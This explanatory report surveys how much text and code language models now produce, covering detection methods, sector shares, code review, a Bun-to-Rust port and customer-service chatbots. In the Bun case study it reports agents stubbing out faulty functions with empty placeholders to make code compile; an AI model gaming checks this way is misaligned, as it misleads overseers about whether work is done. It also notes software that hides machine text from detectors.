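Writers can hide a model's involvement. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's favourite words, which could make their use of models look rarer than it is. Software can disguise a text more thoroughly. Pangram and GPTZero flagged no more than about 4 percent of the machine-written abstracts after Karr and colleagues put them through Undetectable AI, the only disguising program they tested. Companies have less reason than students to disguise their text, so estimates for business writing may be less affected.

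Estimates can also go wrong when nobody is hiding anything. People who read a lot of machine-written text may pick up its vocabulary and use it in their own writing. Newer models may drop the words that gave older ones away. In the marker-word example, each of these changes could leave the observed frequency at 3 percent:

| Situation | Word's frequency in human text | Word's frequency in machine text | True machine-written share | Estimate with the old reference texts |
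|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference texts still accurate | 1% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| People have adopted the word | 2% | 11% | 11% | 20% |
| Newer models use it less | 1% | 6% | 40% | 20% |

If people adopt the vocabulary, even the excess-word bound can be too high, because part of the gap no longer comes from models.

The last row also shows how an estimate can level off while the true share doubles. This matters for *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), in which Liang, Zhang and colleagues report that adoption grew rapidly in four kinds of text, then slowly or not at all from late 2023. They acknowledge that either adoption was saturated or the text had become harder to recognise, and their data can't show which. Later studies can have the same problem if they reuse old reference frequencies, as *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among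 Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) does with word counts from earlier work on biology preprints.

A second method can help show whether a plateau in the first method's estimates is false. When Elazar and Antoniak applied two methods to computer-science review papers, the mixture estimate roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025, while the share that Pangram flagged rose almost sixfold. The mixture method may have missed text from newer models, but the two methods also measure different things, since the mixture method uses only adjectives and Pangram analyzes the whole text.

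False positives are easier to correct for than false negatives, because researchers can measure them on documents from before ChatGPT. They can't measure false negatives the same way, since nobody knows which recent documents are machine-written. Visokay and colleagues take their detection rates from test collections and allow for a limited change after 2021, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data alone whether a detector has begun to miss more machine text or the web contains less of it.

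## How much writing in business, science and public life is now machine-written?

By the end of 2025, most new biomedical papers were probably written with some help from language models, and by August 2026 about a quarter of web pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The shares for newspapers and parliaments are lower. For business writing, the broadest figures end in 2024 and are now out of date.

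These estimates measure different things. Liang and colleagues estimate the share of text that came from models. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) counts every paper in which a model left traces. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) counts every document with at least one machine-written paragraph. Counting whole documents gives higher numbers because a document is included even if a model wrote only a small part of it.

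The web studies also differ in which pages they include. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled English pages of any age for the Pew Research Center. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, looked only at newly published websites, and the marketing firm Graphite looked only at new articles. The Wikipedia figure comes from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). The peer-review figure is Pangram's estimate, as cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026).

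| Texts | Date of figure | Machine-written share | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 687,241 complaints to a US financial regulator | August 2024 (history) | 17.7% of text | Mixture | Liang and colleagues |
| Corporate press releases on Newswire | September 2024 (history) | 23.8% of text | Mixture | Liang and colleagues |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | October 2023 (history) | 5–10% of text | Mixture | Liang and colleagues |
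| 15,919 United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 (history) | 13.7% of text | Mixture | Liang and colleagues |
| Written statements to the UK Parliament | January to April 2026 | 15.5%, at least one paragraph | Purpose-built detector | Suvanto and colleagues |
| Motions in the Swedish parliament | September 2025 to April 2026 | 9.4%, at least one paragraph | Purpose-built detector | Suvanto and colleagues |
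| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89%, any part | Marker words | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Peer reviews for ICLR 2026 | 2026 conference | 21%, whole review | Pangram | *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* |
| 186,507 American newspaper articles | June to September 2025 | 9.1%, wholly or partly | Pangram | *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* |
| Web pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24%, written or edited | Two detectors, corrected for errors | Visokay and colleagues |
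| English web pages | July 2026 | 10%, written or substantially edited | Free version of Pangram, uncorrected | Bestvater and colleagues |
| New English websites | Mid-2025 | 35%, written or assisted | Pangram | Dolezal and colleagues |
| New English web articles | First quarter of 2026 | 49.9%, primarily machine-written | Three detectors | Graphite |
| 2,909 new English Wikipedia articles | August 2024 (history) | 4.4%, significant content | Two detectors | *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* |

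### Business and government

Machine writing spread quickly through business and official prose in 2023. The estimated share of machine-written text in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose from 1.5 percent, the false-positive rate, to 15.3 percent by August 2023, but only another 2.4 points over the following year. In newswire press releases, the share reached 24.3 percent in December 2023 and then stayed level. In United Nations press releases, it rose from 3.1 to 10.1 percent within 2023 and grew slowly after that.

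Liang and colleagues' data can't show whether this levelling off was real, but later figures make it unlikely that adoption stopped everywhere. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that the share of biomedical papers with signs of language model use rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025. Adoption may still have levelled off earlier among companies than among scientists, but confirming that would require newer data on press releases.

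Small and young firms used models most. Models wrote only 3 to 4 percent of the text in job postings across firms of all sizes. Among small firms, the share reached 10 to 15 percent for some kinds of job at those founded after 2015, but mostly stayed below 5 percent at those founded before 1980. Large firms have less to gain from models because they have staff to write their postings and often advertise the same job repeatedly. Liang and colleagues suggest that young firms may also have younger employees.

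Complaints from highly urban areas contained more machine-written text than those from elsewhere, at 18.2 percent compared with 10.9 percent. Areas with fewer graduates had a slightly higher share than areas with more, at 19.9 percent compared with 17.4 percent, even though new technology usually reaches educated people first. These figures compare areas, not individuals. One possible explanation is that models help most where people find formal letters hard to write.

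Suvanto and colleagues looked for machine-written text in parliamentary documents up to April 2026. They trained a detector on statements and motions from before ChatGPT, together with machine-written versions of them. They chose written documents over speeches because models imitate spontaneous speech poorly, which would have made the training texts less realistic. In Britain, the detector flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5 percent of statements from 2026. It also did so in 2.4 percent of those from 2021, almost certainly by mistake, so a small part of the 2026 figure is probably false too. When it judged each statement as a whole, it flagged only 2.1 percent of those from 2026, probably about half a dozen documents, which is too few to establish a jump. The Swedish evidence is stronger because it covers thousands of motions a year. The share flagged as a whole rose in every session,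 from 0.03 percent in 2021–22 to 6.5 percent in 2025–26.

### Scientific papers and peer reviews

Kobak and colleagues' lower bound for biomedical abstracts in 2024 was 13.5 percent. Holzwarth and colleagues, who include Kobak, now estimate 31 percent for that year and 68 percent for December 2025. The lower bound missed model-assisted abstracts that happened to contain no marker word. The new method uses so many marker words that nearly every model-assisted paper should contain at least one. If $p$ is the share of human papers that would contain a listed word and $q$ is the share of all papers that do, the model-assisted share is

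$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

If earlier trends predict a listed word in 70 of every 100 papers, and 97 have one, then 27 of the 30 papers expected to have none contain one. The estimate is therefore 27/30, or 90 percent.

The weak point of the estimate is its prediction for human writing, which extends a trend from 2018 to 2022. If scientists have picked up the models' vocabulary, and 85 percent of human papers would now contain a listed word, the true share in the example is 80 percent, which is lower than the estimate but still means that most papers had help from a model. Surveys also support a high figure. Holzwarth and colleagues cite one by the publisher Wiley in which more than 70 percent of respondents used models for help with writing in mid-2025.

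Earlier estimates varied widely. A review, *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), concluded that around 10 percent of papers from 2024 showed signs of language model use. For computer science, Holzwarth and colleagues point to two mixture studies of the same abstracts from early 2024. Liang and colleagues found 18 percent and another team found 35 percent. The results differed because the teams generated their machine-written reference texts differently.

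Holzwarth and colleagues found traces of model writing in 40 percent of random 255-word passages from December 2025 papers, so models wrote less than nine tenths of the prose. The share was 68 percent for passages from Discussion sections, where scientists interpret their results, and 32 percent for Methods sections, which describe what they did. These figures are probably somewhat low, because short passages give a model fewer chances to use a telltale word.

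Scientists who write in a foreign language use models more. In 2025, the estimated share was 72 percent for papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers and 37 percent for papers from other countries. South Korea had the highest share, at 85 percent, and Britain had the lowest of the 20 largest countries, at 28 percent. Scientists often say in surveys that they use models to translate drafts. For them, the model may replace a translator or a paid language editor more than their own thinking.

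Peer review is different because a review is supposed to contain the reviewer's own judgement. Pangram, which sells detectors of machine-written text, estimates that models wrote 21 percent of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full, but the estimate has not been peer reviewed. Reviewers have a reason to save time. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that ICML, another machine-learning conference, received 24,661 submissions in 2026 and had 17,886 reviewers. ICML adopted two policies on reviewers' use of models and studied their effects in a randomised experiment.

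A third conference, AAAI, instead supplied reviews that it labelled as AI-generated. OpenAI sponsored the trial by providing free use of its models. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), participants preferred these reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. They also complained that the AI misread tables and equations and had trouble separating important problems from minor ones. If participants were right, a reviewer who submits a model's review without reading it fails to provide the human judgement the conference most needs, about which faults matter.

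### Newspapers

Machine-written text is more common in local newspapers than in national ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, whose authors include Emi and Spero of Pangram, found it in 9.3 percent of articles from papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent from larger ones. Many local papers have few reporters. Weather reports, which are routine, had the highest AI scores of any subject. Rates also differed by owner, with two newspaper chains above 15 percent and two other owners below 1 percent.

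The detector found machine writing in 31 percent of articles in languages other than English, against 8 percent of English ones. Most of the non-English articles were in Spanish, and bilingual newsrooms may be using models to translate. To test whether translation itself caused detection errors, the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Translation was more likely to hide machine writing than to cause a false alarm.

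At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, 4.6 percent of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025 contained machine-written text, compared with 0.7 percent of news articles. Politicians, executives and scientists writing as guests accounted for much of the machine-written opinion text. Experienced columnists hardly used models, or their use went undetected.

### The web and Wikipedia

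The two studies of the whole web appear to disagree. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, more than three times the share that Bestvater and colleagues found a month earlier. Both studies took pages from the Common Crawl archive and used the free version of the detector Pangram. But Bestvater and colleagues report the share of pages that Pangram flagged, while Visokay and colleagues add a second detector and correct for errors, including machine-written pages that the detectors missed. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, although the correction is uncertain.

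Machine writing is much more common on new pages than across the web as a whole, where half the pages may be older than ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it in more than a third of pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology, and those pages may not be typical.

Graphite reports that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near 50 percent for five quarters. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) puts the sample at 55,400 English pages of at least 100 words. Visokay and colleagues, by contrast, find that the share across all pages has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before.

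A constant machine-written share of new articles could not produce this by itself. If a web of 100 human-written pages gained 25 pages a year, half of them machine-written, the machine-written share would be 10 percent after one year, 17 percent after two and 21 percent after three, rising more slowly each year. Either publishers are adding pages faster, or people are using models more on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as shop pages and revised old pages.

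Machine-written text is most common on obscure commercial sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5 percent of .com pages but only about 6 percent of pages at American universities and government bodies. When they ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them, the share was 27.5 percent for the least connected, typically small businesses and clubs, and 11.6 percent for the most connected, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Counting pages gives a dog-walking service's website the same weight as a famous one, so machine-written text probably makes up less than a quarter of what people read.

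The share of machine-written text on Wikipedia was low in 2024, but uncertain. Two detectors flagged 156 and 96 new articles as machine-written but agreed on only 45. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* puts language models' impact at about 1 percent in certain categories.

### How much of this is delegation?

An abstract that a scientist had a model polish may add as much to these figures as a press release that a company published without anyone reading it. Few studies separate the two. Among newspaper articles with machine-written text, Pangram classified 57 percent as wholly machine-written and 43 percent as mixed. At the three national papers, about 86 percent were mixed. Local papers therefore seem to have models write whole articles more often, while guest writers at national papers more often combine the model's text with their own. An editor could still have carefully reviewed an article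 classified as wholly machine-written.

Some machine-written text also doesn't replace anything a person would have written. If a website's only writer produces ten articles a month and the owner adds ten from a model, the machine-written share rises from zero to half, though the writer does as much as before. Without a model, many small businesses might have left their web pages blank. A high machine-written share on the web is therefore weaker evidence of delegation than the same share in complaints, peer reviews or parliamentary motions, which people had to write themselves before 2022.

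Readers are seldom told that a text was written with AI. The newspaper study examined 200 flagged articles, each from a different paper. Only seven disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the papers had no public policy on it. Suvanto and colleagues searched their parliamentary texts for the names of models and related words and found no disclosure, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union recommends labelling such documents. Readers can't easily tell for themselves either. In several studies cited by Suvanto and colleagues, people did little better than chance at recognising machine-written text.

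### Does the writing become more alike?

Models have made some habits of style more common. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 on web pages with known dates. Scientists' vocabulary has also converged. Before 2023, papers from countries with few native English speakers used the marker words much less often than papers from English-speaking countries, but Holzwarth and colleagues found almost no difference by 2025.

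It is less clear whether ideas have become more alike. Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar English web pages were in meaning, with 1 being identical. The average similarity was 0.070 between machine-written or assisted pages, a third higher than the 0.053 between other pages, but both figures are low. The machine-assisted pages were also twice as positive in tone. If advertisers use models more than other people do, the subjects of the pages could explain both differences, rather than the models. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant sign that writing styles in general had become more uniform, although 83 percent of the Americans they surveyed believed this.

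Better writing can also make a text less useful to its reader. A carefully tailored cover letter used to show that the applicant had made an effort. On the job platform Freelancer, employers began to give cover letters less weight within six months of the arrival of an AI writing tool, according to *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, simulated a market in which letters no longer reveal ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. This is an extreme case, because real letters may still reveal something. Applicants who write their own letters are also worse off if employers have stopped trusting letters.

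### Errors that nobody caught

Published mistakes are better evidence of unchecked delegation than the share of text that is machine-written. In the newspaper study, researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as machine-written and 100 that it classified as human. They found at least one invented claim that no editor had removed, such as a made-up quotation, in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. They did not match the two groups by newspaper or subject, so weaker editing at small papers may explain part of the gap.

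Scientists have also published references to works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, based on how many more references than expected matched no known publication. The invented references were spread thinly over many papers, not concentrated in a few fraudulent ones, which suggests that many scientists checked most of their references but not all, or were lucky that most were real. Fields that used models more also had more invented references. The scientists who published these references were using models for more than polishing their English.

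Dolezal and colleagues found no significant link between the amount of machine-written text on the web and the rate of false statements. But they compared monthly samples over less than three years, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

Wiki Education, which brings in about 19 percent of new active editors on English Wikipedia, reported in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) that Pangram had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles by its participants. More than two thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they cited real and relevant sources that did not contain the information, which a reader could notice only by opening the source. Staff spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had probably spent producing them.

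Wiki Education then began to guide its participants and intervene when Pangram flagged their work. Its follow-up post, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that the flagged share has fallen every term since mid-2025. In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned AI-generated articles after a community vote, as Çelebi reports in *Wikipedia officially bans AI-generated articles* (2026). Editors may still use models for basic copyedits, and for translations if they know the original language well enough to check the result, according to techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban*. Wikipedia could return this work to people fairly easily because models had written only a small part of it and volunteers had kept writing the rest.

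## How much software do language models write, and what is left to people?

Language models now write most of the new code at some technology companies. People there still decide what to build and whether to release it, but at the one company researchers have followed closely, they read a shrinking share of the code.

Software development leaves better records than most office work. Developers save their changes in small batches called commits, then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the shared code. Many projects do this on GitHub, a website that records who proposed each change and whether anybody else commented on it. Researchers can therefore study how work was checked as well as who wrote it, which they can rarely do with a press release or a web page.

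### What companies report

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated about a quarter of its new code, and it has since reported 50 and then 75 percent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code launched in February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

The companies calculate these figures themselves and define them differently, so Google's 75 percent and Anthropic's 80 percent aren't comparable. Anthropic counts lines merged into production that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders' public estimates of 90 percent or more also include scripts and experimental code. The company considers the 80 percent figure conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and people didn't write all the remaining lines by hand.

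Counting lines can also exaggerate how much work a model did. Suppose an engineer builds a feature in 100 lines, and a model, which writes wordier code, builds an equally useful one in 400. The model has written 80 percent of the code but done half the work. Counting merged changes gives a corrected typo the same weight as a new payment system. Neither count includes the time people spend deciding what to build, explaining it to the model, or finding out why the result fails.

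Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

### Code in public repositories

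In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) made an independent estimate by training a classifier to distinguish human-written from machine-written Python functions, which are blocks of code that each do one job. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before capable models existed. For the machine-written examples, one model described each human-written function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. They used two models because a single model would have produced copies too close to the originals. Given one new function of each kind, the classifier rates the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written about 96 percent of the time.

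They then applied it to 31 million functions from GitHub and estimated the machine-written share for December 2024:

| Contributors' country | Machine-written Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 30.1% |
| Germany | 24.3% |
| France | 23.2% |
| India | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.4% |
| China | 11.7% |

The Chinese figure may be unrepresentative, because many programmers there use a different site, Gitee. In the United States, newcomers to GitHub used models for 41 percent of their code and the most experienced users for 28 percent. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), the version published in *Science*, puts the American share at 29 percent and describes the country's lead as shrinking.

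These estimates cover only open-source Python, and the preprint's data end before agents such as Claude Code came out. Agents are easier to trace than earlier tools because they often sign their commits as co-authors. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used these traces to estimate that 15.85 to 22.60 percent of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents, only months after the tools appeared. By 21 February 2026, the estimate had risen to between 22.2 and 28.7 percent. These figures count the projects that use agents and don't measure how much code the agents wrote.

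Traces also miss a lot of AI use, such as when a developer copies code from a chat window. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects, where use is presumably heavy, and found traceable AI use in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end of the study period.

### Do developers get more done?

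The research organisation METR ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

METR (2026) no longer considers that result a good guide to current tools, though many people still cite it. In a second round, which began in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR also regards the new data as unreliable, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do without it, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.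 A cut in pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour probably also discouraged some people from taking part. The missing tasks are likely to be those where AI helps most, so METR suspects the real gain is larger than it measured.

A mid-sized software firm saw a much larger gain. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the firm labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 before the order.

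The order had little immediate effect. Developers produced about 12 percent more when they started using AI, and their output kept rising as they used it more. Comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 46 percent gain to AI at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the doubling came from company-wide changes, which could include some effect of AI that this comparison removes. The estimate could also be biased because developers chose when to adopt the tools. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

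The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that engineers did not split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The firm was close to an ideal setting, with unlimited access to commercial tools. The gain was small and statistically uncertain in repositories created before 2022.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. It matched each developer with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. After adopting all three, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits, but they worked on only 1.5 times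 as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between what AI produces and human effort at the next stage, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage shows how strong this limit is. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $H$ the human effort spent on reviewing and releasing it, and $Y$ the finished output, with all three starting at 1. If code and effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, then

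$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises output by 26 percent, and code beyond that adds almost nothing.

More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

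The gains may also depend on experience. In the *Science* version of their study, Daniotti and colleagues attribute a 3.6 percent rise in online code contributions to AI. The Complexity Science Hub, Daniotti's research institute, reports that early-career developers did not benefit significantly. These developers used AI the most in the preprint, so heavy use alone does not seem to produce the gain.

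### Why review becomes the bottleneck

A model can produce a change in minutes, but a reviewer has to work out what the change is for, how it affects the rest of the program, and what might go wrong. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. Automated reviewers covered about 19 percent of pull requests at first and 84 percent by the end, while the share with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent.

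People also had less to say about the code they did review. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The following table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the order:

| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
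| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests in total than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. Some of the people who approved without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, and others may have clicked "approve" out of habit, but the records can't distinguish the two.

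The decline in human review did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Reversals of merged changes fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored code. He and colleagues acknowledge that these are weak tests. Somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, and code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

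Automated review may also catch faults that people miss. Anthropic ran its reviewing tool over old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Less human checking could be reasonable if such tools keep improving, but the test suggests that the tool would have missed the other two thirds, and Anthropic still describes human review as a bottleneck.

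Evidence from other projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people other than the author formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without traces of AI, a rate that barely changed after agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very active users may account for it. For developers classed as "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without traces of AI.

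In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 percent of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. The contributor may still have checked the code carefully, and small projects often have nobody else to ask. More worryingly, AI-assisted changes from people with little stake in a project passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from its core members. The pattern was the reverse for changes written without AI, where a newcomer's unfamiliarity with the code was a reason to check their work more closely.

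### Case study: the port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, one engineer, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all of Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript that he had created, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The program had more than half a million lines, and the translation took 11 days. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and mistakes in memory management had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before a program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner has an interest in the project's success, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him.

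Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner read over this work and tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others searched the translation for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewing agents saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at a time, and at the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

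None of this code worked at first. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and then Bun's failing tests. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version exactly as they had checked the old one. They made more than a million checks on each of the three main operating systems. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and Sumner merged the port once every test passed.

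For most of the 11 days, he supervised the process instead of correcting code by hand. A single instruction could repair or damage thousands of files. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work by running commands that undid unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. When asked to make the code compile, some agents replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders, and he tightened the reviewing agents' instructions until this stopped. He also confirmed that the tests were really running and compared much of the new code with the old himself. But the port added more than a million lines, and he relied on the reviewing agents to check the rest.

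The port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. In one, an agent had used a temporary number that limited Bun to about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects needed more than 270,000. A comment beside the number described it as a stand-in, but neither the reviewing agents nor the tests caught the mistake.

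The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code a year, and that the company would never have spent that year on it.

Few projects are this easy to delegate, because the old program specified almost exactly what the new one should do and a very large set of tests already existed. A firm that wants new payroll software has neither, and must first find out what its staff need. The translation also kept the structure of the old code, and Sumner says anyone who understood the original can understand the new version. His team can therefore still maintain Bun, which would be less certain if the agents had designed a new program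 that nobody had studied.

### AI development

Companies that build AI are also delegating part of that work to their models. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision, and the share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. OpenAI reports that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. People also still have some advantage in choosing what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice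 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

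## What happened when companies gave customer service to chatbots?

The Swedish payments company Klarna reported that chatbots handled two thirds of its customer service chats in early 2024, and the American software company Salesforce reported a share of about half in 2025. Klarna's chief executive later said that pursuing lower costs had reduced quality. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew job cuts that it had linked to a voice bot. The quality of customer service is harder to check than new code, which a programmer can test, because a customer who stops writing may be satisfied or may have given up.

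### Models that help support staff

Some companies first used language models to help support staff rather than replace them. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. A tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies that the workers could send, edit or ignore. Its makers had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those handled by the best workers.

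The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT, so the results are a historical baseline. Only two people ran the training sessions, so workers on the same team got the tool at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare each worker's change in performance with that of teammates who were still waiting. Managers chose who went first, which could bias the comparison, but a small pilot that gave the tool to randomly chosen workers showed similar effects.

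Workers using the tool solved 15 percent more problems an hour, up from about two. The least skilled fifth gained 36 percent, and workers with two months' experience did as well with the tool as those with more than six months' experience did without it. The most skilled workers gained little, and the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction fell slightly. Across all workers, the share of problems solved rose 1.3 percentage points from 82 percent, which was not statistically significant. Nearly all the gain came from handling more chats in the same time.

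Workers also seem to have learned from the suggestions. During outages, those who had used the tool for several months still finished chats faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its advice closely. Outages were rare, so the estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that using the tool did not weaken workers' skills.

A later randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, also measured whether customers had to contact support again (Ni, Wang and colleagues, *Generative AI in Action*, 2026). In early 2024 the company gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 support workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. Workers used its text in about a fifth of chats, and sent it unedited roughly three times as often as they edited it. Unedited use grew over the four-week trial, while edited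 use stayed about the same.

Ni and colleagues estimate that using the assistant raised customers' ratings by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. But it did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38 percent of chats. Alibaba had not changed its rules on what staff could offer. A model can help a worker who isn't allowed to approve a late refund refuse it faster and more politely, but that doesn't solve the customer's problem.

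The highest-rated workers did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and slightly more of their customers contacted support again. They also spent longer in other chats before returning to each customer, and Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how they managed several conversations at once.

### Closed chats and solved problems

Companies often judge a chatbot by the share of contacts that end without an employee stepping in, known as the containment or deflection rate. The rate is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how much staff time the chatbot saves, but it doesn't show whether customers got what they needed.

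Suppose 1,000 customers write to a shop's chatbot. It passes 300 of them to a person and closes the other 700 chats itself. Of those 700 customers, 400 have their problem solved, 180 return with the same problem within three days, and 120 give up. The shop could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Closed without a person | 70% |
| Closed without a person, and the customer did not return within three days | 52% |
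| Solved by the chatbot | 40% |

The containment rate can even rise when customers have to ask twice. If the chatbot also closes the 180 repeat chats, again without solving anything, it has closed 880 of 1,180 chats, or 75 percent. A company can avoid this problem by counting how many customers return, but it would then be treating the 120 who gave up as satisfied.

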